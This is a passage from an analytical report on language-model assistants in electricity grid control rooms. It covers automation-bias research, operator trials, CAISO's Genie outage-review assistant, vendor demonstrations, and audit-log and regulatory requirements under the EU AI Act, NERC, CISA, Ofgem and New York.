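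In another experiment, people checked the diagnoses *more* when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. They had a fixed time to decide, so the extra checking may have come from the deadline rather than the automation. Leaving out the recommendation seems a sensible precaution for urgent decisions, but the evidence doesn't support relying on that precaution.

### Explanations, fluent writing and expressions of doubt

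Alarms and diagnostic aids produce short, standard messages, whereas a language model can add a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons might help the reader spot a bad recommendation, or they might make it more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

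Grid explanations vary greatly in how easy they are to check. "Losing the first line would put 125 MW on the second, which can carry 120 MW" is easy to check, because the operator can look up that case in the contingency analysis. "The controller acted early because it expected demand to rise" is very hard to check, even with plenty of time. If the finding applies to control rooms, the first explanation would help the operator catch an error, while the second might just make the advice sound better.

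The same review reports that asking people to decide before they see the advice, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, reduces over-reliance. In Marot and colleagues' example, however, a grid operator has a couple of minutes to accept or reject a remedy, and working out an independent answer could take all that time. It would also remove much of the benefit of having an assistant. The method seems better suited to a shift engineer reviewing a plan for the next day. A lighter version for the operator might ask them to name the line most at risk before the summary appears, although that would need testing.

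Fluent writing may also make readers think they understand more than they do. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who used fluent language-model help with office tasks felt they understood a lot but learned the least. That would be a serious problem at a shift handover, because once the assistant's summary is out of date, the incoming operator may have to work from what she learned.

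*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and persuasive language makes automation bias more dangerous, and that long conversational answers make over-reliance harder to measure. These claims are reasons to run experiments but are not themselves experimental results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses, but notes that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

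An assistant that expresses doubt might make operators more careful, but experiments also need to measure how often operators reject its correct answers. For example, if an assistant gives 100 answers and 95 are right, an operator who accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones will, on average, reject 9.5 right answers and accept three wrong ones. If the designers then add "I'm not certain, but" to every answer and both acceptance rates fall by 20 percentage points, she will accept two wrong answers and reject 28.5 right ones. The warning prevents one error but makes her reject 19 more right answers, and it doesn't improve her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

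These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fall in reliance alone does not prove that a safeguard works. Doubt helps if the assistant expresses it mainly when it is wrong. Small models tend to sound sure of everything, so displaying their confidence next to each answer could make people rely more on wrong answers.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, even when it would help.

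### What grid operators have done so far

Experiments with professional grid operators are very rare. Two that come close to the question had nine participants in total, and neither used a language model.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The tool, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend remedies for problems that a contingency analysis had found. The only participant was a research engineer who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control rooms. He solved a set of scenarios with and without ACAT over three part-days, taking about ten minutes for each.

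The participant was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. He wore a heart monitor because the variation between heartbeats tends to fall as mental effort rises. The readings suggested that ACAT made him work slightly harder early in each trial. He often ignored its recommendations and used the operating manual and his own experience instead. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, and some of its proposals didn't match normal practice.

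This could be underuse of a helpful tool or good judgement about a poor one. We can't tell which, because Wenskovitch and colleagues don't report how many of the recommendations were sound. Either way, the awkward bus numbers probably made the advice harder to accept. A language model could easily replace them with familiar names and explain the action in a confident paragraph, which would make the recommendation easier to follow without improving it.

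In the other study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in a real control room at the transmission operator TenneT. All eight senior operators who used the tool took part. Each did 11 small tasks with it, such as finding the overloaded lines and comparing remedies, and answered questions about trust. Three then did larger tasks freely while the researchers recorded what they did.

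All eight operators completed the tasks, four of them without help. The tool scored 91.7 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload, meaning that operators found it no effort to use. Their trust was more moderate, at 69.2. Only three people gave the usability and workload scores, and the researchers had chosen two of them because they had done especially well on the earlier tasks.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that showing evidence for and against several remedies, as GridOptions does, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, since an operator who has to choose between options has a reason to look at the evidence for each, but the TenneT study didn't test it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, and that a heavier workload might have changed the results.

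How operators used GridOptions bears on whether they will follow a link to the source. The last two steps in using the tool are to open a drawing of the substation and read the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped both because they already knew which switches were involved. This saved time, and nothing went wrong. But if the tool had proposed a slightly different action from the usual one, operators who skipped the drawing could have missed it. Experienced operators may be especially likely to skip the check when the summary sounds familiar.

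### The Greek team's planned experiment

Mylonas and colleagues plan to test their assistant with operators in a simulated control room. The operators will do some of the work with the usual dashboard alone and some with the assistant. The researchers plan to measure how long the operators take to find what they need, how many errors they make, whether their trust matches the assistant's actual reliability, and whether they catch answers that come from the wrong source.

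This would come much closer than the TenneT study to testing whether a reader catches a wrong summary. It would also address a side effect of making information easier to get. The team counted five to eight steps to get a result through the dashboard, and one typed request through the assistant. Some of those steps are choices, such as which data series to open and which hour to simulate. An operator who picks "demand" from a menu knows she is looking at demand. With the assistant, the language model makes these choices, and she has to notice afterwards if one was wrong.

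In the planned within-subject study, every operator works in both conditions, and the researchers compare each person's results across the two. This design suits a small profession because large differences in skill between operators don't distort the comparison. The risk is that people improve with practice. The engineer who tested ACAT got faster as he became familiar with the simulated grid, whichever condition he was in. Researchers usually deal with this by having half the participants start with each condition and by using different scenarios of similar difficulty.

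Using a separate group of participants for each condition avoids the problem but requires more people. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) uses this design in a simulated formaldehyde plant, where one group has a panel of AI suggestions and the other follows the procedures by hand.

Natural errors would be too rare to measure reliably how often operators catch them. At the Greek benchmark's error rate of 3.5%, an operator who made 20 requests would see fewer than one error on average, so the researchers will probably have to insert some. But in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, a single missed alarm was followed by a large fall in later omissions. An operator who catches one planted error may start checking everything, so her response to the first one is the best guide to how she would behave on an ordinary day.

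Counting only the first error shown to each operator gives one result per operator, so estimates from small groups are very imprecise. If a study had eight operators, as at TenneT, and all of them caught the error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% limit). With 30 operators, the limit would be about 10%. Several grid companies would probably have to run the same test and combine their results.

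CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists an evaluation framework from AI4REALNET, the project that funded the TenneT study. The framework has 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, and includes methods for measuring operators' workload and trust. The scenarios also cover the reliability and efficiency of AI tools. The project studies railways and other networks as well as power grids.

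### From students to certified operators

The students in the early experiments had little at stake, so real operators might do much better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It counts nine studies of explainable AI that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all of those four had experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find bias among similar experts doing realistic tasks. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no reason to care whether, for example, a prediction about a criminal was right.

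The comparison is rough because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and because the experts differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so the survey doesn't show which of these mattered. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that certified operators would follow two thirds of wrong instructions, as Skitka's students did. Rates vary widely even among students. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 75% in another, although both used much the same task.

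Other differences make errors harder to catch in a control room than in the laboratory. The students could catch every mistake by checking instruments they knew to be accurate, but a grid operator may have a faulty meter or a state estimator that hasn't solved, or the assistant may give a reason for a decision that no instrument can confirm. The aids in the experiments also failed fairly often. An assistant that is wrong once in several hundred answers gives operators little practice at catching errors, and Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which very reliable automation made people less watchful.

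*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings on whether time pressure worsens the bias as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Heavy workload is a clearer concern. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people stop monitoring automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this. A grid operator handling several line outages and phone calls during a storm faces such competing demands.

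## What utilities and grid operators report from use

Grid companies have published very little about how often professional operators in working control rooms catch an assistant's mistakes. The most advanced case is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the high-voltage grid for most of California. Its assistant helps staff review maintenance plans and doesn't operate any equipment. The other known projects are mostly demonstrations, research in simulated control rooms, or plans, and many of the public descriptions come from companies that sell the technology.

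### Reviewing outage requests in California

Grid staff use "outage" for any line, transformer or generator that is out of service, often for planned maintenance. The word doesn't mean a blackout, although some headlines about CAISO's project could give that impression. Equipment owners send CAISO a request for each outage, and its staff check whether the grid can manage without the equipment.

Suppose two lines with different owners supply a town, and either line can carry the town's whole demand in spring. Both owners ask to take their lines out on the same Tuesday. Either outage alone would be harmless, but together they would black out the town. If an assistant's summary gives one of the dates as Thursday, a reviewer who relies on it might approve both requests. CAISO's later studies use the data in the requests, so they would probably reveal the overlap. They would not reveal it if an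 owner had entered the wrong date in the request itself, so a tool that flags suspicious requests could be very useful.

Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing a day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time across several teams. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the assistant, and is reporting on a 2026 conference panel where CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the project.

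The assistant, called Genie, began as a pilot in 2025. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a retrieval system that answers questions such as which maintenance requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow. (Path 66 is a major transmission route between California and Oregon.) The answers refer to specific past requests and operating procedures. Genie also looks for anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps.

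According to Latitude Media, one part of Genie picks out keywords from the free-text notes in a request, using CAISO's dictionary of terms. Another part compares the request with similar past requests, and others write nightly summaries for the transmission, reliability and generation departments. In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing four such parts separately to find errors in each before combining them.

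By the 2026 panel, Genie was "live in a production environment", according to Khuhro. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. Another part monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change, so it apparently reads current operating data. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the decision. In July 2025, Energy Central's news summary *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* raised the possibility that the software would eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. The later accounts from CAISO and OATI don't describe it triggering such decisions.

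### What CAISO's results measure

Eight minutes for 500 requests is less than a second each. If the 40 hours of staff time cover only the 700 or so new requests, people spend about 3.4 minutes on each. The eight minutes are computer time, so they don't show how much less time reviewers now need. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that total staff time would be CAISO's first measure of success and that CAISO was still working out a baseline. The 40 hours may be that baseline, but Khuhro doesn't give a figure for staff time with Genie in use.

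Khuhro also gives no accuracy figure. Suppose 10 of 500 requests contain a serious mistake, and Genie flags 40 requests, including eight of those 10. A reviewer who looks closely only at the flagged requests will miss the other two. If she used to read all 500 and miss one, Genie has made her much faster but slightly less reliable. These numbers are invented, but CAISO could measure the real ones by running Genie on old requests with known mistakes.

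Someone at the panel asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing its outputs with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the process as a second line of defence. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how often models miss such events. The experiments with cockpit monitors and process-control aids also suggest that people become less effective at catching errors as they come to rely on automation.

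At CAISO, looking up a procedure or a substation diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. CAISO's experience is good evidence that a language-model assistant can fit into a grid operator's daily work and give staff information quickly, but weak evidence that its summaries are right.

### Other trials, demonstrations and plans

DISTRIBUTECH's conference listing *Here, at last* (2026) describes the industry's earlier market-ready uses of AI as low-risk ones, such as customer chatbots and forecasting. OATI sponsored the session that the listing advertised, so it had a reason to present Genie as a breakthrough, but the other known projects are at earlier stages.

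| Project | Task | Stage | Live grid data? | Can it affect control? | Accuracy figure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO and OATI, Genie | Review outage requests and find procedures | In daily use | Apparently, for monitoring | Only through staff decisions | None |
| Statnett, Talk2PowerSystem | Answer questions about grid data | Demonstration, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Amazon Web Services, Co-Operator | Present risks and options to operators | Demonstration, June 2026 | Designed to | Operators act by hand | None |
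| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services | Support decisions in emergencies | Research, announced July 2026 | Tests in a research control centre | No | None |
| Siemens Energy and Orlando Utilities Commission | Recommend switching actions | Announced, July 2026 | Intended | Operators review each recommendation | None |

Graphwise, the software company working with Norway's transmission operator, Statnett, advertises a live demonstration of the chatbot on its speaker page *Alexander Anderson*. It says that only a handful of experts can access the grid's data without the chatbot. In the Netherlands, TenneT's operators have tried GridOptions in a real control room, but that program doesn't use a language model. Public sources in English are mostly American and contain little about how far operators in China or Australia have got.

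Amazon Web Services (2026) presented its "Co-Operator" in slides with a recorded demonstration. The system is designed to combine control-room measurements, forecasts, weather, outage schedules and thousands of simulations, and to give the operator recommendations with their risks and consequences. A vendor's demonstration can show what a system is supposed to do, but the vendor chooses the examples.

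Some utilities are also building their own tools. The grid analytics team at ComEd, an Illinois utility, says in *Large Language Models* that it is developing several language-model applications for business needs, and discusses the risks of using them in critical infrastructure. eGridGPT and SEA-IT, the American laboratory prototypes, have appeared mainly in reports and presentations.

The Siemens Energy project comes closest to controlling the grid. According to the trade magazine POWER, it is one of 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Its software would generate switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The first phase is to produce an open-source prototype and test it against ordinary power-flow methods. POWER doesn't mention a language model, so the software may be the kind of operational agent whose decisions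 an assistant would have to explain. An option could rank first because it is the safest or because operators usually choose it, and a fluent summary could easily give the wrong reason.

### The work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which built ChatGrid, has published a list of possible uses and a plan to test some newer technology. In *Connecting Minds*, Chen and Anderson (2025) propose 20 uses that utilities could realistically deploy, five each for power-system operations, asset management, planning and analytics, and energy management and protection systems. They describe the purpose and approach of each use and give example inputs and outputs. The report is useful for deciding what to build, but it isn't evidence that any of the proposed uses works. It is probably the report that the laboratory later dated to May 2025, although its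 website gives a publication date in August.

Anderson, who also spoke on the 2026 panel, acknowledged that language models have broad knowledge of power systems and are strong at coding, but warned that they invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by writing a query in the wrong language. He wants utilities to describe all their equipment and measurements in a shared standard vocabulary, the Common Information Model, so that software can find the right data reliably. He also wants guarantees that the data are fresh. A shared vocabulary would let a database reject a request for a type of data that isn't in the standard, but it wouldn't catch a valid request for the wrong hour.

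A related PNNL project, *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), uses a language model to turn questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries that a person can inspect. Fixed software then draws the charts. As with ChatGrid, this gives the model fewer chances to miscopy a number.

In July 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to evaluate "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines a language model or other machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. For a grid, that means the physics of power flow. PNNL suggests these systems could help operators decide which lines to shut off during a wildfire, or how to keep power flowing in a hurricane. The partners will test scenarios in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which it describes as a simulated grid control room. They have not announced any results yet.

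A demonstration by the software company GlobalLogic illustrates what explicit rules can add. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column in the trade publication RTO Insider, describes an operator telling the company's system to open a disconnector in a digital twin of a substation. A disconnector isolates equipment, but opening one while a large current is flowing can create a dangerous arc, so a circuit breaker has to interrupt the current first. The system rejected the command, with the explanation that the breaker had to be opened first.

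In a system like this, the language model can interpret the request while a separate rule determines whether to allow it. The operator's wording doesn't affect the result, provided that the model identifies the right disconnector. GlobalLogic says its software extracted the rule from the utility's written procedure, without an engineer coding it by hand. That saves a lot of work, but if the software makes a mistake in extracting the rule, the system will enforce the wrong rule every time. The rule also relies on a signal showing whether the breaker is open, so a faulty signal could make it permit a dangerous action. Like eGridGPT's digital twin, the rule checks the action but not the explanation.

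### The case for assistants in the control room

Supporters point to the floods of alarms and dozens of screens that operators already deal with. Vikas Singhvi of EPRI told the 2026 panel that operators face more data and more scenarios than before, often with less experience of unusual conditions. The American Public Power Association quoted Shrirang Abhyankar, one of ChatGrid's researchers, as saying in 2024 that the existing tools "can be cumbersome" and that navigating them can slow decisions. A few minutes spent looking for the right procedure could matter a great deal when a storm has damaged several lines.

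An operator working without an assistant will also overlook some alarms near the end of a night shift, so an assistant that is occasionally wrong might still leave her better informed than she would be alone. In Skitka's flight experiment, an imperfect monitor improved the students' overall results. Grid companies would have to measure how often their operators miss things now to find out whether an assistant would help them too.

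PNNL's Todd Hay argues that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, much faster than a person can respond. This is a good reason to automate some controls, but not to use a language model for them, since the one in the Greek digital twin took about two seconds to answer. An assistant could help the operator understand such an event afterwards.

### The case against variable answers

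Critics object most strongly to assistants that might give a different answer each time. Yuriy Yuzifovich, GlobalLogic's chief technology officer for enterprise AI, told Knuckey that a popular assistant finds the right web source about nine times out of ten, and that systems restricted to a company's own documents behave similarly. Such a system usually gets the answer right, but "when it doesn't, you don't know when". Knuckey considers that risk unacceptable when an assistant advises an operator during switching or guides a crew restoring power after a storm. A summary that wrongly lists a line as dead could kill somebody working on it.

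Yuzifovich's figure is a rough impression of web searches, not a measurement on grid documents. He also has a commercial interest, because GlobalLogic sells systems that it presents as more reliable. But PowerBench supports his general point, since some models in that test retrieved nearly all the evidence they needed and still gave many wrong answers. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe retrieval as a way of reducing hallucinations, which can be true even if the remaining errors are hard to spot.

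Knuckey sets four requirements for a reliable system. It should give the same answer to the same question under the same conditions, rest on structured knowledge, indicate when it can't answer, and let operators trace its reasoning back to the source documents. The first requirement doesn't ensure accuracy, because a system that always reports the wrong hour would meet it. But repeatability lets engineers reproduce an error and fix it, and it keeps two operators who ask the same question from getting conflicting reports.

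The column also argues that an assistant saves no work if a person has to verify every output, but that depends on how long the check takes. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to find a paragraph in the procedures by hand. An assistant finds one in 10 seconds, and she takes 30 seconds to check it. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten and she then searches by hand, the task takes her 70 seconds on average (40 + 0.1 × 300), saving nearly four minutes. But if the assistant writes "No single loss would overload a line", she can confirm that only by going through the contingency results, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The objection holds for summaries like this unless separate software can check them.

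### Tasks that each side would allow

Despite their contrasting language, both sides would use AI to search procedures and records and to help plan maintenance, as long as people can trace the answers to their sources. EPRI Journal lists summarising technical documents, answering engineering questions and drafting procedures among the uses that utilities are exploring. Errors in these tasks could still do harm, but somebody usually has time to find them. GlobalLogic's own examples include a live system that helps maintenance teams at a nuclear plant plan their work together.

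Supporters and critics disagree about whether an assistant should give operators advice during an event. Supporters would let it interpret alarms and recommend an action, with the operator making the decision. Anderson's proposed design would also run a contingency analysis on the recommended action before the operator relies on it. Critics would not accept a recommendation from a language model whose answers vary, even with an operator in charge, because the operator may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

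Critics still accept some use of AI in switching, but they want fixed rules to decide what is allowed. The system in GlobalLogic's demonstration takes a switching instruction in plain language, which goes further than Genie does. Supporters could accept fixed rules for a disconnector, where the rule is simple and written down. That would be much harder for a storm restoration, where operators may have to choose between several permitted actions with incomplete information, and the assistant's summary may influence their choice.

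### Reconstructing what an assistant did

Both sides want answers that operators can trace, but utilities may not be able to trace them yet. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that AI already helps utilities forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. It says that uneven outputs and outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. The article's summary quotes "one expert" as saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

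The summary gives neither the expert's name nor their employer, so readers cannot tell from it whether the expert has a commercial interest, such as selling auditing software. "Most utilities" is the expert's estimate, not a survey result. The claim is plausible because utilities designed their records to show what equipment and people did. To reconstruct an assistant's answer, they would also need the question, the records it retrieved, the tools it ran and their results, and the model version.

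Another Utility Dive article makes a similar claim about software that monitors computer networks for attacks. In its example, AI reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, and most utilities could not explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. An assistant that turns 300 alarms into a paragraph about six of them raises the same problem. If one of the other 294 turns out to matter, the utility will want to know whether the search failed to pass it to the assistant or the assistant left it out of the summary, and the paragraph alone cannot show which happened.

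A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cites a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### No reported incident

None of these accounts describes a grid incident caused by a wrong language-model summary. This is only weak evidence of safety, because assistants have not been used for years in many control rooms during real emergencies. The one clear case of daily use is in planning work, where later checks give staff several more chances to catch a mistake.

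An invented example shows how little a quiet year would prove. Suppose an assistant reviews 500 requests a night and describes 1% of them wrongly, which is five errors. Reviewers catch four of the five, so one gets through each night. Only one in 100 of these would endanger the grid if nobody noticed it, and later studies catch 95% of those. The expected number of incidents per night is then

500 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

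or about one every five and a half years. There would be an 83% chance of getting through the first year without an incident, even though the assistant was making five errors a night. If the utility then used the same assistant during switching, where there may be no later study, the same error rate could do far more harm.

An incident might also happen without anyone connecting it to the assistant. If an operator misunderstands the state of a line after reading a wrong summary, investigators may record only an operator error, especially if nobody saved the summary. And utilities don't generally have to publish errors staff catch in time.

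Those caught errors would be much more informative than the absence of accidents. CAISO's reviewers work through Genie's reports every day, so they could record each false statement and important omission they find, and how they found it. Another team could check a random sample of reports against the original data to estimate how many errors the reviewers miss. A few months of these records would provide the first published error rate from daily use at a grid operator, and other utilities could use it to decide which tasks an assistant is ready for.

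## What regulators require and what a summary can prove

A regulator usually reviews a grid decision weeks or months after it was made and has to judge whether it was justified. An assistant's summary may be the easiest document in the file to understand, but it is weak evidence unless the utility also kept the records it summarises.

### Four records of one decision

The invented town from the first section has two lines that can each carry 120 MW and a local 40 MW generator. At 14:05, an operational agent recommends starting the generator at full output, and the operator accepts. The next morning, an assistant writes this for the file: "Demand had reached 165 MW, so the agent started the local generator to let either line supply the town alone. The operator reviewed the contingency analysis and approved."

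Suppose the utility also kept three other records:

| Record | What it contains | What a regulator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Demand was 165 MW at 14:05 | With the generator running, losing one line would still have put 125 MW on the other |
| The agent's inputs and output | Demand of 150 MW, measured at 13:50, and advice to start the generator at 40 MW | The advice was right for 150 MW, but the data were 15 minutes old |
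| The operator's approval | Accepted after 20 seconds, without opening the contingency results, which showed the time of the data | The operator missed a chance to notice the old data |

The summary is wrong about the result, because neither line can carry 125 MW, and wrong about the operator's review. It also implies that the agent had the 165 MW demand figure. A language model could easily write such a summary if it were given the day's final measurements and a procedure that requires operators to review the contingency analysis.

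A regulator who had only the summary would conclude that the action secured the town and that the operator checked it properly. The regulator needs all three other records to correct these conclusions. The measurements alone, for example, would make the agent look incompetent, although its advice was right for the data it received.

A more careful summary wouldn't solve the problem. To judge operators fairly, a regulator has to know what they could have known at the time, and a summary written afterwards easily mixes that with what was learned later. Even if every sentence is true, the reader can't tell from the summary what it leaves out. A summary is most useful as a guide to the other records, with each sentence linked to the entry that supports it.

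### What the log has to contain

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the fullest official advice on such records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with their times, and giving the system its own identity in the log. Otherwise, if an assistant works through an operator's account, its queries may appear in the log as the operator's.

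To reconstruct the decision about the town's generator, an investigator would need more than that:

- the measurements that the agent received, the time of each one, and any that were missing
- the versions of the agent, the language model, its instructions and the grid model
- every tool call, with its inputs and raw result, including failed calculations
- the exact text and options on the operator's screen
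- who approved the action, when, what they opened first and what they changed
- the order that went out and what the equipment then did.

CISA advises utilities to push data out of the control network to the AI system, so that an attacker can't enter the network through that system. The assistant then works from a copy of the data, which may lag behind the grid. The log should therefore record both when an instrument took a measurement and when the assistant received it.

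The utility has to save the assistant's actual text, because it may not be able to produce the same text again. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. A cloud provider may also have replaced the model by the time a regulator asks for the text.

If the operational agent is a trained controller, the utility should save the controller too. An engineer could then test a stated reason months later by rerunning the controller with one reading changed, which a log alone doesn't allow.

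CISA acknowledges that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one. It also leaves open whether today's explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. It suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, but if a language-model assistant writes that documentation, the result is another summary and can be wrong in the same ways.

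### Whether the EU AI Act covers an assistant

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity among these. Under Article 3, a safety component performs a safety function, or its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

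An operational agent that switches lines to prevent dangerous overloads could well fit this description. Whether an assistant fits it depends on the assistant's intended use. A tool that writes monthly reports on past outages probably does not fit, since a mistake in a report would not directly endanger anyone.

A tool that shows an operator during a storm which lines are near their limits is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that it protects nothing directly, because its text goes to an operator, who also has a separate alarm system, and not to the equipment. But the Act's article on human oversight covers high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for people to act on, so an advisory role alone can't exclude a system. The case for including the tool is strongest if operators rely on it to filter alarms, because they might otherwise miss the danger.

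Article 6 also exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. A supplier relying on this exemption must document why it applies. Sorting alarms by time might qualify. A statement such as "The grid is secure against any single loss" would be much harder to defend as preparation, because it could determine what the operator does next.

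The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply to Annex III systems, including those for electricity, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028.

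### What the Act would require

If an assistant is high-risk, Article 12 requires it to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum contents of the log, such as the input data and the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for electricity. A utility's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 but lack some of the details needed to reconstruct the town's decision.

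The utility must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short, because European grid operators must report and justify certain remedies at least once a year. A utility that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before it wrote the report.

The supplier's instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances that could make it dangerous. This would be an improvement for utilities, since most suppliers of grid assistants have published no accuracy figures. But a system could score well on a single accuracy figure and still often give false reasons for control decisions.

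Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. It also requires suppliers to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness was only a weak safeguard in Skitka's experiment, and an operator could meet every condition in Article 14 and still miss the old data in the town's example.

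The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but the right does not cover critical infrastructure. So a customer who lost power because of an assistant's mistake could not use it to find out what had happened.

### Binding rules and advice in the United States and Britain

In the United States, NERC files its reliability standards with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose approval makes them binding. NERC also issues guidelines, which grid companies may ignore. For example, the guideline on very large electricity users is non-binding, but NERC plans to file standards for these users by the end of 2026, according to the *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* from Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC.

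The binding standards apply to the grid company whether or not its operators use an assistant. For example, the requirement for regular real-time assessments still holds when a language model reports the results, and a fluent report on a failed calculation would not meet it.

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, control who and what can access the grid's important computers. A practitioner writing on Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid, but that CIP does not prevent a language model from advising an authorised person. This is one person's reading, not NERC's. If it is right, a false summary could lead an authorised operator to take a harmful action without anyone breaking a CIP rule. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* (2026), NERC has published a roadmap in which it looks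 for gaps in the CIP standards, but a roadmap does not create new duties for grid companies.

NERC also discussed AI in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its response to a request from the US Department of Energy. The comments focus on how AI could support reliability and set no requirements. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists the certification of AI among the unsolved challenges. High-voltage grid operators must pass a NERC exam, but there is no equivalent test that an assistant must pass before it advises them.

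In its document, CISA warns that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. CISA uses "safety" to mean protection from physical harm. It expects language models to be used mostly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the control systems. CAISO's review of maintenance requests is close to this use, while an assistant that interprets alarms during a storm is much closer to making safety decisions.

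A utility could follow CISA's warning by having the operator make every decision, but this wouldn't remove the risk. CISA notes that false information given to decision-makers can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment. It therefore advises utilities to learn how often a system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and to set thresholds below which they return to ordinary methods. This advice is voluntary, although after an accident a regulator could reasonably ask why a utility ignored it.

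Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, takes a similar approach to AI predictions in its draft *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*. It advises companies to use AI alongside existing methods, work out how it could fail and what the consequences would be, and understand how accurate it needs to be. A grid company applying this advice to summaries would decide in advance how often an assistant may leave out an overloaded line and which other system would catch the omission.

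Ofgem has also discussed possible uses of AI with companies and independent experts. Its *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) describes a one-day event on two hypothetical cases, a customer-service chatbot and an infrastructure application. Events like this can help companies understand what the regulator expects, but they don't test whether an assistant's statements are true.

### New York's order

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to report how they use AI. So far this is a request for information, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The first reports are due within 60 days, by 16 November, so the commission has no findings yet. Utilities will then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use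 of AI* (2026).

Each utility has to list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with widely accepted frameworks for governing AI, and use the information to consider what new regulations are needed. Utility Dive quotes the order, which lists hallucinations, configuration errors and "functional brittleness" among its concerns. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, accepts that some uses may benefit customers.

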